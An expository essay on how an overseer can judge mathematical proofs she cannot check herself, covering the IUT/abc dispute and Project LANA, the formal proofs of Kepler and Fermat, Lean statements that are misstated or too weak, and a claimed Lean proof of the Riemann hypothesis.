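An overseer can, however, test an AI system more extensively than a mathematician would accept. She can keep one version fixed and give it hundreds of new problems that resemble the work she needs done and whose answers she already knows. The score shows how often that version is right on problems of that kind. But if the system produces timetables and a single bad one could cause a collision, she still has to check each one.

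## Locating the dispute when experts cannot agree

An overseer cannot rely on reputation when respected experts contradict one another. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claims to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The papers present what he calls *inter-universal Teichmüller theory*, or IUT. They fill more than 700 pages in print, are written in his own vocabulary and depend on many of his earlier works. Specialists still disagree about whether IUT proves the conjecture, but in 2026 a group of mathematicians narrowed the question to a single equation, which they could neither prove nor refute.

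### The conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, and let c be their sum. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, much larger than c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so d is 30, less than a quarter of c.

The conjecture limits how often c can exceed d by a wide margin. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states that for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε). The sum 3 + 125 = 128, for which d is 30, meets this condition if ε is 0.4, because 30^1.4 is about 117, but not if ε is 0.5, because 30^1.5 is about 164.

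The abc conjecture allows any finite number of exceptions, so a single sum can't refute it, and checking more sums can't prove it. Mathematicians therefore have to judge Mochizuki's argument.

### Multiplying without adding

IUT aims to prove a related conjecture about elliptic curves. Each curve has a height h, which roughly measures how large the numbers that describe it are, and the goal is an upper limit on h. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the idea, based on raising numbers to the Nth power. With N = 3:

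- 2 × 5 = 10, and 2³ × 5³ = 8 × 125 = 1,000, which is 10³.
- 2 + 5 = 7, but 2³ + 5³ = 8 + 125 = 133, while 7³ is 343.

If we match each number x in one copy of the whole numbers with x³ in a second copy, the matching preserves multiplication but not addition.

The height of a whole number x is log x, and cubing x multiplies its height by 3. Mochizuki claims that for elliptic curves a similar matching leaves the height almost unchanged. The heights on the two sides are N·h and h, so if they differ by at most a small error C,

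N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1).

With N = 11 and C = 40, for example, h could be at most 4.

The same claim is false for whole numbers. If 3 log x ≤ log x + 10 held for every positive whole number x, log x could never exceed 5, and no whole number could be larger than 148. Mochizuki acknowledges that the problem looks hopeless in this case, so the theory has to use something special about elliptic curves.

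The inequality is known to hold for a few curves. Project LANA (2026), the group that narrowed the dispute, explains in its interim report that each of these curves has a special subgroup, and dividing the curve by it gives a new curve. The quantity that measures height is N times as large for the new curve, but the map between the two curves limits how far their heights can differ. Almost no curves have such a subgroup, and IUT tries to reproduce its effect for curves without one.

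Mochizuki works with two copies of the arithmetic surrounding a curve, joined by a link that preserves multiplication but not addition. He then has to show which facts carry over from one copy to the other. Cubing whole numbers also preserves multiplication but not addition, and some facts carry over. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and that of their cubes, 1,728 and 5,832, is 216, or 6³, because common divisors depend only on multiplication. Project LANA gives a similar toy example and warns that it is far too simple for understanding the real argument. Heights are harder to carry over, and Mochizuki claims to do so only up to a small error.

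### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The dispute concerns one step in the third paper. Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that uses only what the two copies share to reconstruct an object from one copy in terms of the other. The reconstruction is inexact in three ways, which Mochizuki calls *indeterminacies*, so the algorithm produces a collection of possible regions instead of a single one. Corollary 3.12 is an inequality that he derives from this output. Without most of the technical apparatus, the derivation in Project LANA's account goes like this:

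1. Take an object called the q-pilot in the right-hand copy, and calculate its size there directly.
2. Use the link to match it with an object in the left-hand copy, the Θ-pilot, which plays the part of the Nth power.
3. Apply the algorithm to find the regions that the Θ-pilot might occupy.
4. Express these regions in terms of the right-hand copy.
5. Enclose them all in one larger region, and calculate its size.
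6. Conclude that the size from step 1 is no greater than the size from step 5.

The sizes are logarithms, so they can be negative. In the simplified picture, the size from step 1 is −h and the size from step 5 is at most −N·h + C. Step 6 then gives −h ≤ −N·h + C, which rearranges to N·h ≤ h + C.

Step 6 needs a justification. Suppose a customs officer's colleague works out from the shipping papers that a crate weighs between 40 and 60 kilograms. The officer can conclude that the crate being inspected weighs no more than 60 only if the papers describe that same crate. Mochizuki argues that steps 2 to 5 are another way of calculating the size of the q-pilot, and he calls the two ways "tautologically equivalent". If he is right, the q-pilot's actual size is among the possible sizes, and so can't exceed the largest.

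He supports this with three properties of the algorithm. One is that its output is "linked" to its input by an isomorphism, a matching that preserves structure. Project LANA points out that any two objects of the relevant kind are isomorphic, so saying that an isomorphism exists adds no information. Any two lists of five names can be paired off, but that doesn't show they name the same people. The project concludes that "link" needs a more precise definition before anyone can write the argument in Lean.

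### The objection of Scholze and Stix

In March 2018 two German arithmetic geometers, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then published a report arguing that this part of the proof has a problem so severe that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

The theory measures sizes on many separate copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix argued that an inequality between two sizes means nothing until one has identified the copies consistently, just as one can't compare a price in yen with a price in euros without an exchange rate. They drew six of the copies as a hexagon, which reduces to this square:

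```
 Θ-pilot's scale  ---- link --->  q-pilot's scale
        |                                |
      × 11                              × 1
        |                                |
        v                                v
  real numbers    ---- same --->   real numbers
```

The factor on the left is the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to ((ℓ − 1)/2)², where ℓ is a prime number chosen to suit the curve. For ℓ = 11, it is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. A diagram *commutes* if all routes between the same two corners give the same result. This one does not, because going down the left side multiplies by 11, while going across the top and down the right side multiplies by 1.

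According to Scholze and Stix, Mochizuki told them that the diagram commutes up to a "blurring" caused by the indeterminacies. They replied that the blurring would have to be at least as large as the mismatch, which grows like ℓ². In the example, the final inequality would become something like 11h ≤ 11h + C. That is true for every h, so if the copies are identified consistently, the argument puts no limit on the height.

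Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had equated objects that the theory must keep distinct. He agreed that the mismatch arises for anyone who works within a single copy of the arithmetic, but denied that his own argument does so. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) adds that Scholze and Stix never proved, or even precisely stated, a logical connection between their simplified version and the original. They wrote only that they were confident that restoring the details would not change their conclusion. In a June 2022 email to Stix, *Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT*, he proposed resuming the discussion and asked for a response within about three months. He writes that he has made many such offers and that Scholze and Stix have refused to respond.

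It is reasonable to ask for this connection from anyone who claims to have refuted the theory, because a fault in a simplified version might not be in the original. But the reply does not justify step 6. O'Neil argued in 2012, long before the Kyoto meeting, that whoever claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. On that view, a reader who cannot follow step 6 need not show that it is wrong before declining to accept the theorem. Mochizuki often quotes a European Mathematical Society rule against his critics, though they could equally apply it to him. The rule is that authors should announce new theorems only if they believe they can provide full details promptly.

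### Publication and Joshi's position

The four papers appeared in 2021, after a long review, in a journal of Mochizuki's own institute. Fesenko defends the choice of journal in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*. He writes that specially appointed editors made the decision, and that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the field IUT draws on most, are based in Japan. This explains why the journal could find qualified referees, but an outsider can't learn from it how they satisfied themselves about step 6. Publication changed few minds. Critics considered the problem raised in 2018 unresolved in the printed version, and supporters still said that the critics had misunderstood the theory's logic.

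Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) concludes that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that every mathematical assertion in Scholze and Stix's objection is false, and that his own papers complete the proof. Mochizuki's argument compares and averages quantities over many different versions of the arithmetic of a curve. According to Joshi, Mochizuki never defined these versions precisely enough to prove that more than one exists, and Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly inferred that there could be only one. Joshi says he constructs many, using number systems called perfectoid fields.

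Mochizuki also rejects Joshi's work. In his 2025 report he compares Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of chatbots and says that Joshi has published no research in the two relevant fields. An outsider can't judge the construction from Joshi's publication record. Counting experts wouldn't help either, because Joshi agrees with Scholze and Stix that the published proof is inadequate, but with Mochizuki that the strategy works.

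Others tried to make the dispute easier to examine. *The Statement of Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12, Initial Theta Data* (2020), the first of three papers on Mochizuki's inequalities, deals with the setting of the corollary and does not attempt a proof. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in IUT.

### Eighteen months of meetings

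The mathematician Fumiharu Kato began preparing Project LANA in the autumn of 2023. He wanted to examine the theory by writing it in Lean, and he was impressed by the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had formalized a theorem of Scholze's. Commelin and Topaz joined him, as did the arithmetic geometer Kiran Kedlaya and, from Mochizuki's side, Hoshi. The project has a little over ten members.

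The project aims to be neutral, and its members have ties to both sides. Its funding is less balanced, since Kawakami, who had offered the prize, also supports it financially. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Commelin recalls that when people asked whether Lean should be used on IUT, he said it should only if experts in the theory took part. Nobody could type the papers into Lean line by line, because someone first had to explain what the lines meant.

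The team held intensive discussions it called bootcamps. At the first, in Japan in February 2025, members could not see how to compare the q-pilot with the object the algorithm returns, an obstacle they came to call "the wall". They did not know whether the fault lay in the paper or in their own understanding. In Canada that May, they worked through the theory's main constructions. By July, in Tokyo, they could express the wall as a question about whether a particular diagram commutes, or whether a particular isomorphism is the identity. In the Netherlands in November, they studied new explanations from Mochizuki and began to use rough Lean code in their discussions.

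Topaz and Kato sent Hoshi written questions before they met in San Diego in February 2026. They asked how the algorithm's input and output are related, what it means for an isomorphism to be "essentially the identity", and why the q-pilot should be among the possible outputs. After a week of discussion, the team confirmed that the difficulty was whether the diagram commutes once one allows for all three indeterminacies. The team found that the proof seems not to be fully written out yet, but did not conclude that IUT is wrong.

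The Leningrad seminar took five evenings to accept de Branges's proof, while Project LANA took a year to agree on what it did not understand, even with a leading expert on the theory explaining it. In March 2026, Hoshi said he had not yet fully fulfilled his role because many members still felt that there was an insurmountable wall, but he did not say that the proof had a gap.

### The equation that remains

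Project LANA's interim report, published on 17 July 2026, restates the problem as a comparison between two ways of converting one scale into another. The first scale has a marked unit and is preserved by the link, while the second measures the volumes of regions. The volume that a conversion assigns to the marked unit determines the conversion.

- The conversion η_q assigns it the volume of a region that comes directly from the q-pilot.
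- The conversion η_S assigns it the volume of a region that the algorithm reconstructs, starting from a chosen region S.

The project aims to show that η_q = η_S for some suitable S, and its members believe that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture would then follow. S must stay within what the indeterminacies allow. Otherwise, one could enlarge or shrink S until the conversions agreed, but the region in step 5 could then be so large that the inequality would give no useful bound on h.

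Scholze and Stix asked a different question. Project LANA agrees with them that the hexagon doesn't commute and that repairing it would make the inequality useless. But the hexagon compares sizes on opposite sides of the link, whereas in the project's reading, Mochizuki compares two sizes on the same side and uses the link only to help construct one of the objects. Scholze and Stix also left out much of the data that the algorithm uses and did not represent the three indeterminacies separately. The project therefore concludes that their diagram does not by itself establish a flaw. It calls its own equation "not manifestly false" but has not proved it.

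Both analyses place the problem between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and both concern the identification of copies of the real line. Scholze and Stix also argued that small changes could not save the strategy, while the project takes no position on how hard a repair would be. Many of its members, though not all, believe that the original paper contains no proof that could be formalized.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit read the result less cautiously in *Various and Sundry* (2026). He wrote that the project had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had reported one, so the journal had published a proof with a gap and its refereeing had failed. A commenter objected that the report locates the difficulty differently, and quoted its discussion of the hexagon. Woit replied, in what he called a non-expert opinion, that this changed nothing because Mochizuki had still not given a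 convincing argument for the step.

Woit's criticism of the published text is well supported. A dozen capable readers, with Hoshi's help, could not find a full justification for the step, and a published proof is meant to give such readers one. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) states that the papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations are equivalent. But the missing justification doesn't show that the equation is false, and the abc conjecture could be true even if the equation is false.

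Project LANA has suspended judgment. Its members do not rule out a gap, but say they may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. They plan to refine the open question until it can be written in Lean, and to continue their discussions with Mochizuki. No later verdict from the project is known. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that the claimed proof still divides specialists, and that mathematicians are trying to stop the conflict from overshadowing anabelian geometry.

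### Code with assumed steps

After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote a Lean skeleton of the argument leading up to the wall. Mochizuki's group used it to write rough code for the disputed point and discussed that code with Topaz online. Project LANA welcomed the exchange but found that the code still contained many black boxes, parts nobody had filled in, and did not get past the wall. Outsiders may not be able to check this finding. One passage of the report says the project released its Lean code on 17 July, but another says it decided not to publish the code with the report.

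Mochizuki, writing in April 2026, was much more positive. He considers the logic of IUT simple and already well verified, so he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate. He describes a vicious circle: mathematicians will not study the papers without some confidence that the theory is correct, but cannot gain that confidence without studying them. A precise record that a machine can check in a fraction of a second could break the circle. He thinks his group's skeletal code already records the logic of the final part "in a nonnegatable fashion", though he also writes that it is not yet detailed enough to release and works as communication only for readers who already understand the basic set-up.

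Lean can serve this purpose, and it did help the two groups discuss the same statements. But code can communicate an argument without proving its conclusion. Mochizuki's code covers only the last part of the argument from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, starting from an intermediate result he calls "3.11.5", a name that does not appear in the published papers. His group was still writing code for the part before it. He plans to prove Theorem 3.11 itself in Lean later, followed by the results of the first two papers and of about twenty years of earlier work. Until then, Lean can confirm at most that the corollary follows if everything assumed along the way is true.

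An assumption can contain the whole difficulty. Lean would accept a proof that if 3 log x ≤ log x + 10 for every positive whole number x, then no whole number is larger than 148. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is absurd because the assumption is false. Similarly, a skeleton of IUT that assumed η_q = η_S would pass every check without giving anyone a reason to believe the equation.

A reader of such code should therefore start with the list of assumptions. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the railway's AI system has shown that a timetable is safe. They ask the system to write its argument as a skeleton, with every unproved step stated separately, and discover that they agree on every assumption except one, which is that "section 14" in the timetable is the same stretch of track as "section 14" in the signalling plan. One engineer had taken this for granted, while the other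 remembers that the signalling plan leaves out the platform. They still don't know who is right, but they now know which two documents to compare.

The engineers can also try the skeleton on a timetable they know is unsafe. If the argument is valid, at least one of its assumptions must be false for that timetable. If they can't find a false one, either an assumption is too vague to test or the skeleton doesn't prove what they thought it did.

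## Deciding what a formal proof must state

Lean could not settle the dispute over IUT because nobody had managed to write out the disputed step. A complete formal proof has no assumed steps, so an overseer can accept it without reading it if the proof assistant works properly. She still has to read the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant.

A formal proof is worth asking for when someone can state the claim exactly and the statement is much easier to check than the proof. It adds little when a result already has a certificate that is easy to check, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Until 2026, formalizing most new theorems also took too much work to be practical.

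### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It reduces the problem to one ball and its neighbours, then uses computers to list every arrangement that might be a counterexample and rule each one out.

Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on the proof for years until they quit from exhaustion. They found every claim they examined in detail to be essentially correct but could not reliably check every step. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

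Hales announced in 2003 that he would write a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014. The proof took about 20 work-years to write and is about half a million lines long. Checking its nearly one thousand inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

The formal proof did not answer the referees' question about the 1998 manuscript, because Hales had rebuilt the argument around a different way of dividing up space. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) say in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they cannot claim the original was free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small mistakes and one significant one. As with Emel'ianov's version of de Branges's argument, the theorem no longer depends on the original proof.

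The team wrote the final statement with as few concepts as it could. Mathematicians usually define density as a limit of ratios of volumes, which requires a theory of volume. The formal statement only counts points. Each ball has radius 1, and V is the set of the balls' centres, so any two points of V are at least 2 apart. The statement is:

For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V are closer than r to the origin.

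Simple arithmetic connects this bound to Kepler's claim. N balls of radius 1 have a total volume of N × 4π/3, and a spherical container of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3, so the balls fill about N/r³ of the container. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r. The first term is 0.7405, and the second shrinks towards zero as the container grows. The term cr² allows for effects at the container's edge.

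The statement would be false without the cr² term. In the cannonball packing, each ball touches 12 others, whose centres are 2 away from its own. If one centre is at the origin, then 13 centres, including that one, are within 2.1 of the origin, but πr³/√18 is only about 6.9 when r = 2.1.

A different mistake would make the statement worthless. If someone wrote "for every packing V and every r ≥ 1 there is a number c" and left the rest unchanged, one could choose a separate, large enough c for each container, and the claim would hold for any packing, however dense. This version contains the same symbols as the correct one, and HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales mainly used, would accept a short proof of it.

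The team thought its proof was most vulnerable to an error in another statement. Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer had used Isabelle to verify one part of the proof, which classifies the graphs that could describe a counterexample. HOL Light takes a hand-translated version of their result as an assumption. If the translation is wrong, both programs could have worked correctly without proving the Kepler conjecture.

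### A check that the author asked for

Hales wanted a formal proof because his referees had given up, while Peter Scholze wanted one for a theorem that hardly anyone had tried to referee. Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proposed replacing topological spaces, the usual setting for studying continuity, with new objects called *condensed sets*. According to Quanta Magazine, topological spaces are awkward for algebra. Whether the new framework could handle the real numbers depended on Scholze's theorem, which had a difficult proof.

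Scholze still had small doubts about the proof. Study groups around the world had worked through other parts of the theory but, as far as he knew, none had reached this proof. He also expected people to use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed, as Voevodsky's false lemma had.

In December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged the Lean community to check the theorem. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the work, had asked him to explain in public why it mattered. Commelin told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he was afraid of spending two years on the check only to hear that everyone already knew the result was true because Scholze had proved it.

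The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished on 14 July 2022. A participant in a Lean community chat described how uneven the work had been. Scholze's text takes under ten lines to reduce the theorem to a concrete claim about undergraduate-level objects, then proves that claim in about eight pages. The community formalized the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took over a year. It used advanced concepts that Lean's library did not yet contain, and the final statement needed them too.

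### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Hales's and Commelin's teams wrote their proofs by hand. In *autoformalization*, AI converts ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this became practical in 2026. In September 2025, people still had to step in whenever the AI got stuck on the prime number theorem. By March 2026, the company Math Inc. had autoformalized the 24-dimensional version of Kepler's problem in about as many lines as the Kepler proof.

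Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it with help from Richard Taylor. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced a complete formal proof in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, including some 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

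Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant for a human-led formalization of a more modern proof. He compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the work, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He values it as evidence that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature, including parts he trusts less.

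The agents wrote the intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and these reviews caught several of the false ones early. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about. Mistakes like this waste effort, but they do not put the final theorem in doubt, because a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false lemma.

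Unfamiliar definitions in a proof are also harmless to the final theorem. A definition in Lean works like an abbreviation, so any proof that uses one could be rewritten as a longer proof without it. Adding definitions is therefore a conservative extension, which means that any theorem that can be stated without them can also be proved without them, if it can be proved at all. Claude's proof uses thousands of pages' worth of advanced concepts, but its conclusion mentions only whole numbers, powers and order. An overseer who wants to know whether Fermat's theorem is true can ignore all the other definitions.

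She cannot ignore them if she wants to use an intermediate theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of the code with the papers it was based on. For each part, one AI agent listed where the code and the paper matched and where they differed, and a second agent checked that list against both.

The most instructive difference is in the definition of "modular". The proof turns a supposed solution of Fermat's equation into an elliptic curve, then shows that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form that does not exist. Modular forms are highly symmetrical functions that can be written as a series in powers of a variable q. The textbook account that Claude followed defines a modular elliptic curve by geometric properties, such as the existence of a certain map onto it, while the Lean definition compares numbers.

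Take the curve y² + y = x³ − x². If x and y are remainders on division by 2, all four possible pairs satisfy the equation. Counting one extra point "at infinity" makes five, and 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. With remainders on division by 3, there are again four solutions and the extra point, and 3 + 1 − 5 = −1. The modular form that belongs to this curve begins

q − 2q² − q³ + …

The coefficients of q² and q³ are the same two numbers. The Lean definition requires such a match at every prime except certain ones. Deriving the textbook's map from these matches requires a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the code during the comparison.

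Other intermediate results apply only to the curves that arise from Fermat's equation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that none of the famous theorems in the code, such as Kenneth Ribet's, "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Asher found no established error in either the papers or the code. The comparison was selective and relied on AI readers, so it may have missed some differences. None of these could weaken the final theorem.

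### A false statement that compiles

Even Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state wrongly. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a collection of Lean code, especially if AI wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the other three concern the check itself. He illustrates the first question with a short Lean definition named after the theorem. The definition covers every a, b, c and n in ℕ, and its core is `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, which means that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

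Lean compiles the definition because the statement is well-formed. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version that Claude proved adds the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c.

Buzzard's mistake makes the claim too strong to prove, so the worst outcome is a wasted search. Mistakes that make a claim too weak are more dangerous, because the search can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In an extreme case from a Lean community (2024) discussion, a contributor defined a statement called `GoldbachConjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2 and proved it in one line. Anyone who read only the final line would see a theorem named after Goldbach's conjecture, with a valid proof.

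A condition that nothing satisfies has the same effect. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. In a statement with a dozen conditions, two may contradict each other without anyone noticing.

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but belongs to a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 results that come with Lean code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader could wrongly assume that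 it did.

### Testing a statement

An overseer can start by looking up the definition of each term in the final statement, then of each term in those definitions, until she reaches terms she trusts. In Lean these are usually those in Mathlib, the community's main library, because experts check what goes into it. This would expose the false Goldbach immediately, but it is less reliable when a definition looks right, as Buzzard's does to anyone who starts counting at 1.

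She can then try particular cases, especially extreme ones such as zero, the empty set or the smallest allowed value. Buzzard's version fails at the first case, and the Kepler statement without cr² fails for a ball and its 12 neighbours. She can rule out contradictory conditions by asking for one example that meets them all.

Proving general consequences covers more ground. Hales and colleagues published a theorem that lists properties of the terms in their statement. It includes the usual rules for square roots and distances, and a test of π. For every n, π/4 differs by at most 1/(2n + 3) from the sum

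1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1).

Since the permitted difference shrinks to zero, only one number can pass for every n. No mistaken definition of π would satisfy this test.

The Liquid Tensor team did the same for the real numbers. They proved that Lean's real numbers form an ordered number system in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one, and that any other such system matches this one exactly. A reader who accepts that description doesn't need to know how Lean constructs the real numbers.

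The theorem Scholze wanted checked states that certain objects, called Ext groups, are all zero. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* points out that the team "could have defined Ext to be 0", which would have made the theorem true but meaningless. Proving that Ext is nonzero in a case where it should be nonzero rules out that definition.

In the simplest setting, the first Ext group describes the different ways to build a larger group from two smaller ones. For example, a pair of light switches and a four-hour clock each have four positions, and each is built from two copies of a two-position system. They behave differently because flipping the same switches twice always restores the original setting, while moving the clock forward an hour twice does not. Since the two copies can be combined in more than one way, this Ext group is not zero, and a definition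 that made every Ext group zero would fail the test.

The overseer can also have two people write the statement separately and then compare their versions. Anthropic did something similar by deriving Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's theorem from Claude's. A separate tool then confirmed that the proved statement exactly matched the one in a reference file that used only Mathlib.

Any two true statements are logically equivalent, because each follows from the other, so a proof of equivalence does not show that they mean the same thing. Now that Lean has a proof of Fermat's theorem, it would accept a proof that the theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. It is better to compare the definitions, by proving that both versions pick out the same objects. The Kepler team had to do this for two definitions of a planar graph, which is a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. One definition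 described a procedure for drawing the graph, and the other used a formula relating its numbers of points, lines and regions.

The two authors should also work independently. Two copies of one AI model may both wrongly treat ℕ as excluding 0, and their matching statements would then give false reassurance.

### Statements that need the new concepts

For Kepler's and Fermat's theorems, the tests take a few hours at most, because the final statements use old and simple concepts. Other statements are much longer when the definitions they need are included. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about the geometry of polynomial equations. It needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. A reader would have to check those lines, which contain no proof, just to know what the conjecture claims.

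Organisers of formal challenges try to avoid this. The maintainers of Lean's AI formalization leaderboard look for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. They also review each new problem carefully before accepting it.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file with the final statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions. Many of these define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

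A smaller classification, the primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), illustrates how strong this evidence is. Suppose someone tries to prove that a given list contains every prime below 10.

- If the list leaves out 7, the claim is false and no proof exists.
- If the list wrongly includes 9, the claim is still true, so a proof exists.
- If the definition of "prime" wrongly excludes 7, a list without 7 also has a proof.

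If someone had misdefined a sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so a successful proof makes such a mistake unlikely. The proof does not rule out a list that includes groups it shouldn't, or an error in the definition of a simple group. Proving that every group on the list is simple and has the expected size would catch many of the remaining mistakes.

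Mathematicians can run such tests on the sporadic groups because they have studied these groups for decades. Scholze could likewise tell the Lean team how condensed sets should behave. When an AI system has just invented a concept, the overseer has no known examples to try, no expected properties to check, and no one else's definition to compare.

The overseer can still ask for a consequence in terms she knows. Suppose a system proves that every "calm" number is the sum of two squares, and its definition of "calm" runs to 3,000 lines. She asks which familiar numbers are calm, and the system proves that the calm numbers include every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Together, the two theorems show that every such prime is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. She can check that statement without reading the 3,000 lines, because "calm" no longer appears in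 it. If the system can't supply such a consequence, she must learn what calm numbers are before she can judge what it has proved.

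## Deciding whether the machine's verdict can be trusted

An overseer who is satisfied with a formal statement still has to decide whether to believe a report that a computer has accepted the proof. Mathematicians had little other evidence in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

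He released the code on 20 November. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's libraries certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. They worked through the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release. Torres (2026) summarises these in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* as whether the code compiles, whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug.

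### A statement older than the proof

For complex numbers s with a real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the Riemann zeta function to other values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes exactly the values −2, −4, −6, …. This version excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

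Alpöge did not write this statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it as part of Mathlib more than a year before he released his proof, so nobody chose its wording to suit that proof. His release also proves four theorems that extend the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, shows that two of the release's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One defines the four extra statements, and the other proves all five theorems by citing results from the remaining files.

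### From source files to verdict

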